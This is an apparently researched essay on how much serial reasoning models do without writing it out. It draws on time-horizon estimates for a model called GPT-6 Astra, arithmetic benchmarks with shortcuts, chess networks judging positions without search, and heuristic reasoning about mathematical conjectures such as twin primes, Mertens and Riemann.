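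One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on such tasks. The objection is serious because the invented results largely determine the estimate. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the median estimate is over an hour. When the researchers instead left out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, they got 9 minutes, which is probably too low. Astra is clearly better than earlier models, but it is uncertain by how much.

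How long a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many serial steps it requires. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle in which each entry restricts the others, but well over an hour on some other tasks. A person may need half an hour for a mathematics problem because they must try several approaches one at a time, while a network can try them in parallel or recognise the type of problem at once.

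Another experiment supports this. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89% when the researchers added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to the prompt. In a standard transformer, the extra tokens don't make the forward pass deeper, but they give the network more positions where it can calculate in parallel. Some of what looks like a long chain of reasoning may therefore be many calculations done at the same time.

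### Chains of facts

Rohan Subramani tested Astra more directly with questions that require several facts in sequence. In one, the model has to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30%. Subramani then lengthened the chain by replacing "Belgrade" with a description.

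| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra almost certainly knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet having to retrieve this fact first cut its success rate from 62% to 20%. Each question had only 20 to 50 attempts, but Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five links when some facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. A person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, far less than Astra's estimated time horizon.

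*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that on a lookup benchmark, by contrast, Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. This may be because a network can shorten a chain when all its links are in the prompt. If A points to B and B points to C, it can connect A directly to C, and do the same throughout the list at the same time, so ten links take only about four rounds. It can't easily do this with facts stored in its weights, because it has to identify the river before it can retrieve the right fact from thousands about rivers.

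### What is known about Astra's depth

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the "depth of the computation graph" of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki did not specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer.

The rest is reporting and inference. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, relays a story from the technology publication The Information that part of Astra is a looped transformer. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks The Information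 may have misunderstood the method. He points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as any extra layer does, but doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning.

Doubling the depth might explain most of this jump in ability. In experiments on open models, *Think Fast* found that the time horizon doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At that rate, doubling the layers would raise Sol's time horizon from 3.6 minutes to about 22, compared with Astra's 30.9. But the researchers had little confidence in the exact ratio, looping probably helps less than adding new layers, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep Sol is.

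Subramani suggests that looping might help in a way that depth doesn't measure, by sending the data through the early layers again. An ordinary network may store a fact in those layers but not compute that the fact is needed until the data have passed them. This would fit the results on chains of facts, but so would better training on an ordinary network.

### An answer reached without every step

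Arithmetic avoids the problem of stored facts, because every step is in the prompt. The LatentMathBench benchmark consists of randomly generated programs. Each variable starts as a small number, and each line replaces one variable's value, for example by subtracting c from b or by dividing d by a and dropping the remainder. The model must immediately give the final value of one variable. Each line is followed by a comment with a blank for the current value, which gives the network a place to calculate but contains no answer.

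Astra could handle programs about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, before its success rate fell to 50%. This seemed hard to reconcile with Astra's computation being at most twice as deep as GPT-4's.

However, a program has fewer dependent steps than lines. The example published with the benchmark has 20 lines, but only 11 of them affect the answer. The other nine calculate values that later lines overwrite or that the answer doesn't use. Some of the 11 don't depend on one another, so a network could do them at the same time. The longest chain of dependent steps has eight.

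In a program with only one variable, every line acts on the result of the line before. Yet on some long programs of this kind, Astra appeared to predict the final value without doing every step. The benchmark's creator attributed this to statistical tricks, which are possible because some operations make certain results much more likely than others.

Suppose each line of a program replaces x with ⌊x/3⌋ + 1, which means dividing by 3, dropping the remainder and adding 1. Starting from 80, x becomes 27, 10, 4, 2 and then 1, where it stays. Every whole number from 0 to 80 reaches 1 within five steps, so a thousand-line program of this kind that starts in that range ends at 1. A model doesn't need the exact starting value or the intermediate results to give that answer.

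Realistic programs mix such steps with others, but the same principle applies. Each division by 3 maps up to three different values to the same result, so after several divisions the earlier values have little effect. If the last ten lines of a program with hundreds include enough divisions, a model can start from a rough guess of the value just before them, compute only those ten lines, and still get the right answer. Protein folding converges in a similar way.

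To prevent this, the benchmark's creator made two new versions, one that only swaps the values of variables and another that uses only addition, subtraction and XOR, applied to each binary digit in turn. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still handled programs about three times as long as the others could, so the tricks don't account for most of its lead.

### Remembering the start doesn't force every step

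Swaps lose no information, because anyone who knows the final arrangement and the list of swaps can work backwards to the start. The same is true of adding, subtracting or XORing a known number. Different starts therefore always lead to different results, so a model with the wrong value halfway through will get the wrong answer, and it can no longer guess the answer from the last few lines.

The model doesn't have to go through the lines in order. If the starting number is 9 and the lines XOR it with 5, then 3, then 5 again, the two 5s cancel, so the result is 9 XOR 3, which is 10. In general, a network can combine the constants in pairs, repeat this with the results until one constant is left, and then XOR that constant with the starting number. For a thousand lines, this takes ten rounds of pairing and one final XOR.

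Mixing XOR with addition prevents such simple cancelling, and the benchmark's creator considered the one-variable version with these operations probably the best test of purely serial calculation. But this version also has a shortcut, at least when every line uses a known constant. The last binary digit of x flips when the constant is odd and otherwise stays the same, so one can find its value at every line in parallel by counting the odd constants up to that point. Those values and the constants determine all the carries into the next digit, so one can then find that digit in the same way. If the numbers have eight binary digits, eight such stages replace the whole chain, however long it is.

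This shows that a parallel method exists, but Astra may not use it. The method is much less obvious than guessing a small number after many divisions, and training may never have led to it. Astra's results on this version could come from working step by step, from partly merging neighbouring lines, or from some of each. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone and would have to look inside the network.

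Swaps fit the same pattern. A network of fixed depth could in principle track any number of swaps among four variables. With five or more variables, it would probably need a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, so a thousand swaps would take only about ten rounds.

Repeated squaring modulo a large n differs from all these chains because merging its steps saves no work unless the factors of n are known. Two squarings combine into raising to the fourth power, but computing a fourth power still takes two squarings. A chain resists shortcuts only if its result depends on the starting value and its steps don't combine into anything quicker to compute.

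A correct prediction about research is therefore weak evidence that the model worked through the research internally. Suppose a model names the second electrolyte in a single word, and the ten-year programme later confirms the choice. If the ranking doesn't depend on the programme's early mistakes, the model could have reached it from the equivalent of the last few lines of a calculation, such as what chemists already know about how these materials decay. Only a question whose answer depends on each early result would show whether the model had followed every step.

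## Chess positions judged without search

Benchmark scores can't show how Astra reaches the result of a long program. Chess-playing networks are easier to study because researchers know which calculation the network replaces and how much computing that calculation takes. Some researchers have also examined what happens inside the network before it outputs a move.

### How an engine searches

A conventional chess engine tries each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply, and so on to some depth. It estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches, then works backwards, assuming each player picks the best available move. Suppose White can play A or B. Black has two replies to A, which leave White with a 60% or a 30% chance of winning. Black will choose the second, so A is worth 30%. If the first reply to B that the engine examines leaves White with a 20% chance, B is worth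 at most 20%, and the engine can reject it without examining Black's other replies.

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each player, means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. If the engine always examines the best move first, alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 54,000 without changing the result. The work still grows exponentially with depth.

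Stockfish, the top-rated chess engine, searches with alpha-beta pruning. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses Monte Carlo tree search. Leela's neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The search concentrates on the moves that look promising and revises the estimates as it goes deeper. Leela then plays the move the search has examined most often. In April 2026 Stockfish had an Elo rating of 3652 and Leela 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, with a draw counting as half a win.

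### Fifteen billion verdicts from Stockfish

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict, without search, the chance of winning that the chess engine Stockfish would estimate for a given position and move. The training data came from 10 million Lichess games, which contained about 530 million different positions. Stockfish ran for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion estimates.

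The network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. This takes one forward pass per legal move, but the passes are independent of one another, and no program works through the opponent's replies. Memorization can't explain the results on chess puzzles, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
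| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero's network, one pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with 400 search steps | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's network, one pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search steps | 2858 | 99.6% |

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, pointing out that online ratings are well above ratings from in-person games and that nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls.

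### Where the network fell short

Some of the network's failures came from missing information. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a repetition is near.

Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to score every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. The network therefore didn't favor faster wins, and could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. It could correctly rate its position as winning on every move and still draw. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish step in when the network's five best moves all scored above 99%. Stockfish confirmed that the position was winning and chose among those moves, so the network didn't play these positions entirely without search.

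The remaining failures were errors of calculation. Most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder that the opponent exploited. Miłosz and colleagues measured how such errors increase with depth in a newer network, which found 99.9% of one-move forced checkmates, 92.6% of three-move ones, 77.2% of four-move ones and 58.0% of five-move ones. Part of the decline occurs because longer checkmates require more correct moves. But the success rate for the first move alone also falls, from roughly 94% at three moves to 83% at four and 75% at five, if it is estimated by dividing each figure by the one for a checkmate one move shorter.

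### Newer networks, and what search still adds

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer network, which is designed around the geometry of the board. The network chooses a move in one pass and reached 2374 on a scale that puts Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299. It needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for theirs. A version that evaluates the result of every legal move reached 2466. Miłosz and colleagues trained the one-pass version further by having it play against itself without search, but gained at most about 17 points. Small rating differences between tournaments mean little. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three 2024 networks between 2403 and 2584 and put the middle-sized one above the largest.

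Search still makes a large difference. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself, beat an earlier champion-defeating version by 100 games to 0 (Google DeepMind, 2017). It had a rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone had 3,055, slightly below the program that beat the European champion in 2015. The chess engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) shows a similar gap, rising from 1,658 with its network alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 of those points.

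### How many answers repay the search

Training a network on search results is a form of amortisation, because the slow computation is done before anyone asks a question. Stockfish produced 15.3 billion training verdicts at 0.05 seconds each, which would take 8,864 days, or 24 years, on one processor. In Ruoss and colleagues' timing test, the network took 57 milliseconds per position and Stockfish took 1,525. Each answer saves about 1.47 seconds, so the network must judge about 520 million positions, or play 13 million games of 40 moves each, to save as much time as the training verdicts took. This estimate leaves out the computation used to train the network on 128 specialised chips, and treats a second on one kind of hardware as equal to a second on another.

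The break-even point is close to the number of training positions for a general reason. Suppose N solved examples cost s each, training costs T, and the network's answers cost c each. The network breaks even after

(N × s + T) / (s − c)

answers. If c is much smaller than s, this is at least roughly N. So a network has to answer about as many questions as someone solved to train it, and more once training is included.

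Even this comparison is too favorable to the network, because its answers are worse than Stockfish's. In the same timing test, Leela took 116 milliseconds with 400 search steps, twice as long as the network, and was 559 points stronger. A network combined with a modest search therefore made better use of computing time than a larger network without search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that, on small boards, ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much search during play.

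Training a predictive model takes less computation if the solved examples already exist. Monroe and colleagues describe generating games by self-play as by far the most computationally intensive part of AlphaZero's method, since it typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position. They avoided this step by reusing games that Leela had already played. Published research could serve the same purpose for a predictive model, since laboratories have already run the experiments.

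### Questions nobody has ever settled

A network needs many solved examples because a single verdict reveals little about which features of a position matter. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, their larger networks began to memorise the training data and did worse on new positions. The examples must also vary. In a test with a small network, the researchers sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, so common openings dominated the training data. The network solved 50% of puzzles, compared with 83% when every distinct position was equally likely to be sampled.

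A predictive model's training examples should resemble the questions people will ask it. Fischer random chess has the same pieces and almost the same rules as ordinary chess, but shuffles the starting position. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network fell from 2054 to 1539 when it played this variant. Miłosz and colleagues found that training a network only on puzzles raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating in ordinary games by about 260 points.

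If laboratories had finished thousands of long tests on many battery materials, a network trained on the results might predict which of three new electrolytes will last longest. It would have much less relevant data if no laboratory had ever completed such a test. It could learn from shorter tests or related materials, but Fischer random chess suggests how much accuracy a network can lose when the problem changes even slightly. Running thousands of ten-year programmes to train a network makes no sense if the funder needs only one answer.

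AlphaGo Zero seems to be an exception, because it started without any solved positions. It could create its own examples because the rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game, with almost no computation. Search found better moves than the network alone, the network learned to predict the moves that search selected, and the improved network made the next search stronger. A battery model can't do this by itself, because someone has to test the battery to check a prediction.

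### Future moves inside the network

A network that outputs only a move might still compute later moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on the network from the chess engine Leela, run without the engine's search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network receives the puzzle's starting position and outputs only the knight move.

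The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, chosen to affect Leela's move strongly and the weaker network's only slightly. They ran Leela on both versions, then copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. Replacing the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88 at layer 10. That would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55.

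They also found a component that often passes information from the destination of the second move back to that of the first. When they set one of this component's numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a small, simple model, called a probe, to read the destination of the second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The trained network therefore contains this information, and the interventions show that it uses it.

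The evidence covers only hard puzzles that the network solved, and only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the analysis to later moves and reports signs that the network also considers alternative lines. The seventh move, counting both players' moves, was near the limit of what Cruz could detect, and the effects varied greatly with the type of position.

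In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the experiments on 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The probe could still identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The last layers tended to replace sacrifices with safer moves. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training method did not cause these failures, since the search that produces Leela's training data would have put 93% of its weight on the correct move.

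In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network processes candidate moves along largely separate, parallel pathways. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced this error to the network giving too much weight to defence.

These networks therefore do a small part of the work that a search would do. They represent a few future moves, whereas an engine may examine thousands of sequences. Nobody has shown that they pass through each future position in order, as a simulation would, and Jenner and colleagues found that the opponent's reply had little effect. A model that outputs only a research verdict might likewise represent some of the experiments leading to it, or even the people doing them. Sandmann and colleagues' results raise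 the possibility that it would work out a surprising answer internally but still output the conventional one.

### Endgames that needed exhaustive calculation

Leela's learned judgement can also mislead its search. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position in which the network gave its highest probability to the wrong move, and the search explored more than a million positions without finding the forced checkmate. Alpha-beta search would typically find such a checkmate almost at once.

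For positions with few pieces, programmers have replaced judgement with endgame tablebases, which store the result of perfect play for every position. The calculation works backwards from checkmates, which are marked as lost for the player to move. A position is won if some move leads to one already marked as lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one marked as won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules until no more positions can be marked, and the remaining positions are draws. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts these tables, which give perfect moves by lookup, with engines, whose moves usually aren't guaranteed to be perfect.

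Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The longest forced win takes 549 moves, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Finding it took 1,097 rounds of backward calculation, one for each move by either side. A computer can process many positions at once within a round, but each round depends on the one before. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a 262-move win from the six-piece tables and wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

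A tablebase amortises computation but does not generalise. It answers instantly only because someone has computed and stored every answer, and a seven-piece tablebase cannot judge a position with eight. Nobody has proved that these endgames lack a simpler rule. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to determine the winner in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Like the time hierarchy theorem, their result does not rule out a shortcut for a single case, such as the ordinary board.

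Experts were wrong about at least one of these endings. For more than a century, players believed that a knight could usually hold a draw against two bishops, partly because of a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 Ken Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. A model trained on the chess books of 1980 would probably have predicted a draw.

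## Mathematical conjectures judged before the proof

For more than a century, chess players trusted a mistaken judgment about bishops and knights that nobody had checked by calculation. Mathematicians also form confident opinions about unproved statements. Some of these opinions rest on arguments that fall well short of proof but lead to accurate predictions, while others rest on long runs of confirming examples, which can be surprisingly poor evidence.

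### Counting twin primes without finding them

Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10⁸, for example, about one in 18 is prime. A heuristic argument, which gives a reasoned estimate instead of a proof, can therefore treat each number x as if it were prime at random with probability 1/ln x.

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Adding up this probability for every n up to 10⁸ gives an estimate of 333,530 pairs. The true number is 440,312, so the estimate is 24% too low.

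The error comes from treating n and n + 2 as independent. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9. For n and n + 2 this happens only when n is one less than a multiple of 3, which has probability 1/3, so the estimate should shrink by a factor of 3/4. For any odd prime p the factor is

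(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²,

which is 15/16 for p = 5 and gets closer to 1 as p grows. Multiplying the factors for all primes gives about 1.3203. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this correction in 1923.

| Twin primes below | Assuming independence | With the correction | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 162 | 214 | 205 |
| 10⁶ | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 10⁸ | 333,530 | 440,368 | 440,312 |

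The last estimate is off by 56. If twin primes occurred at random, it would typically be off by about 660, the square root of the count. Hardy and Littlewood couldn't prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, but their formula predicts about 2.5 × 10⁹⁵ pairs below 10¹⁰⁰, too many to list.

The uncorrected method can also fail completely. For n and n + 1, it predicts 333,530 pairs of primes below 10⁸. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Overlooking a single fact can make a heuristic estimate wrong, which cannot happen with a valid proof.

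Aaronson (2026) uses the same random model to explain a simple version of the Riemann hypothesis in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, the number of primes up to n differs from the model's prediction by at most roughly √n, as would be expected from ordinary random variation. For n = 10⁸, the model predicts about 5,762,209 primes, give or take 2,330. The actual number is 5,761,455.

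### Nine hundred million confirming cases

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any n of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The number 1 has none, which counts as even. Of the numbers up to 10, five have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and five have an even number.

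Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that Pólya's conjecture is false. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that it first fails at 906,150,257, so checking the first 900 million numbers would have turned up no exceptions.

Those checks were far from independent. The odd group's lead averages about 0.685√n, but an infinite series of waves pushes it up and down. Each wave comes from a zero of the Riemann zeta function, which is an input that makes the function equal zero. These zeros determine how the primes are distributed. The slowest wave completes one swing each time n grows by a factor of about 1.56, so it swings only about 45 times between 2 and 906 million. The odd group loses its lead only when enough waves push the lead down at the same time, and near 906 million they have to cancel an average lead of about 20,600.

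Franz Mertens made a similar conjecture in 1897. It concerns the whole numbers up to n that are not divisible by any perfect square larger than 1, which excludes numbers such as 12. Mertens conjectured that for every n above 1, the count of those with an even number of prime factors and the count of those with an odd number differ by less than √n. By 1979 mathematicians had checked this up to 7.8 billion. After the first few hundred numbers, the difference never rose above 0.571√n.

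Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without counting any further. They calculated the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 decimal places, then used a recent algorithm to search for a place where the largest waves nearly coincide. This showed that the difference exceeds 1.06√n somewhere, but did not give a specific counterexample. János Pintz later showed that the conjecture fails for some n with fewer than about 10⁶⁴ digits. No computer could count that far, but the proof established the outcome without simulating the process.

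The computations were misleading because the largest swings seem to grow extremely slowly. Steve Gonek conjectured that, relative to √n, they grow like a power of ln ln ln n. This triple logarithm is about 1.1 when n is ten billion and reaches 2 only when n is near 10⁷⁰³. Checking a billion cases instead of a million therefore adds very little evidence.

There were better reasons to doubt both conjectures. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that either one would require infinitely many exact relations among the zeros, and nobody knew any reason for such relations to exist. The random model also counted against them. In an endless series of coin tosses, the lead changes hands infinitely often and eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the square root of the number of tosses. Both conjectures were false, so a crude argument about why the pattern should break was a better guide than billions of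 examples.

### Prices for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about whether a conjecture follows from the axioms, because it gives every logical consequence of the axioms probability 1, even if people will need a century to find the proof. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for reasoners who are still working out what follows from what they know.

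"Logical Induction" describes a market that trades shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 80 cents corresponds to a probability of 80%. Each day the market sets prices, and a separate program publishes more theorems, so that every provable sentence eventually appears. Traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell on day n in time polynomial in n.

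On a given day, a trader's holdings have a possible value for every way of labeling sentences true or false that doesn't openly contradict the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days, these possible values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. Such a trader risks only a limited loss for potentially unlimited gains. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

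One consequence is that if every sentence in a sequence is provable, and a program can write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

To see why, suppose these prices were 90 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the sentence to be proved, and then buy the next cheap share. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than 90 cents, so it would exploit the market. (The full proof makes the trader's purchases vary smoothly with the price.) The same argument works for any price below $1.

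For example, suppose a program always outputs an even number, but takes so long on input n that the proof for that input appears only on day 2ⁿ. As n grows, the day-n price of "the output for n is even" will still approach $1. If a sequence has no pattern that a trader can use, the prices instead approach the frequency of true statements in the sequence. If Rule 30's centre column looks like fair coin tosses to every such trader, the price of "cell 2ⁿ is black" will approach 50 cents.

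Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It runs a growing list of traders, limits each one's budget, and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined trades can't make money. To enforce the budgets, it has to examine combinations of truth values, and 30 sentences have more than a billion possible combinations. The algorithm shows that a logical inductor can exist, but it is far too slow to use.

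The guarantee also applies only in the limit. The prices may be wrong for the first trillion sentences, and the theorem doesn't limit how long they take to improve. No computable deadline for accurate prices can cover every sentence, for much the same reason that no universal fast predictor exists. A program could run the market until the deadline for the sentence "this program outputs 1", then output 1 only if the price was below 1/2.

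### Estimating an average from a program's structure

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu sought a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that estimates a precisely defined quantity from a set of arguments about it. The estimator treats two quantities as independent unless an argument connects them. In the twin-prime example, it would start with an estimate of 333,530 and revise it as it received the arguments about divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on. They left open whether a general estimator of this kind exists.

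Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that has since turned the question into something easier to test. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues introduced the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling* (2025). People normally estimate a program's average output on random inputs by running the program many times. According to the principle, some method can do at least as well by reasoning from the program's structure. For example, if a program outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who only ran the program would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single 1.

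Neural networks are a harder case because their parts are rarely independent. Suppose x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same with −x. Each has an average output of 0.399. If they were independent, their product would average 0.159, but the product is always 0 because the two are never positive at the same time. An estimator therefore has to account for how neurons vary together as well as their averages.

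ARC's method does this one layer at a time. It describes the neurons' outputs with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants measure how pairs vary together, and higher-order cumulants capture departures from a bell curve. The method calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from the weights and the previous layer's cumulants, without running the network on any input.

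Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this on simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling for the same accuracy. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method can also take longer to run even when it needs fewer operations, because the team had not optimised it for hardware, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

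The advantage was larger for rare events. The method could estimate a probability of roughly two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many runs would almost certainly have produced no examples of the event.

In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) developed related methods for other random problems, including random permanents. Permanents are hard to compute exactly, but estimating them is easier.

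Wu and colleagues conjecture that reasoning from structure can match any other way of estimating such averages, provided the estimator also knows how training produced the network. If they are right, researchers could estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play. This is far beyond current methods. The method works because random weights keep the neurons' outputs close to a bell curve, and training can create exceptions that matter. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest trained network ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that a substantial effort to understand one with 432 had not succeeded.

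In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates two bets behind this work. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". The second, which Christiano gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. The second bet matters more for predicting research, because an explanation doesn't save any work if finding it takes longer than doing the research.

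One of ARC's own conjectures also failed. If N samples give a squared error of 1/N, the errors for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to infinity. ARC conjectured that some structural estimator always does slightly better, making the total finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues confirmed this for several kinds of problem in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026), but reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, which only requires an estimator to match sampling, is still open. The failed conjecture had looked plausible partly because it held in the cases ARC knew how to solve.

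### Short theorems with very long proofs

Neither prices nor heuristic estimates include a proof. The proof may be enormously longer than the theorem's statement, and there is no general formula for how long it will be.

Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem n symbols long had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. To find out whether a statement of n symbols was provable, one could calculate f(n) and check whether any string of up to that many symbols was a valid proof of it. This would take an impractically long time, but it would always finish with the right answer.

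The method would also settle whether any given program eventually stops. If a program stops, a record of its run proves that it does. So in any standard system of arithmetic that never proves that a program stops when it doesn't, "this program stops" is provable exactly when it is true. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops, so f cannot exist. For any computable function, however fast it grows, some theorem's shortest proof is longer than the function's bound.

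A true-or-false verdict takes one bit for any theorem, but no computable function of a theorem's length limits how long its shortest proof can be. This result concerns the theorems of each length whose shortest proofs are longest, and it doesn't show that the theorems mathematicians care about are among them. The proof that ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros fits on five pages. Kurt Gödel also pointed out in 1936 that a stronger set of axioms can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function of their length.

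### The Riemann hypothesis after 167 years

Bernhard Riemann called the Riemann hypothesis "very probable" in 1859, but set aside the search for a proof because he didn't need one for the work at hand. By 2021 computers had checked about 12 trillion zeros, and all of them lay on the line the hypothesis predicts. That alone should not have convinced anyone, because the Mertens conjecture had also passed every numerical check before it was disproved. But the random model gave an independent reason to expect the hypothesis to be true, and in the 1940s André Weil proved a close analogue for curves over finite number systems.

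Littlewood disagreed, writing in 1962 that the Riemann hypothesis was probably false. But *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes it as a statement that "everyone believed was true" by the time Yates was at school. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume it. They could rely on it for decades without a proof, as long as they stated the assumption.

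On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis produced with Claude. It is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning.

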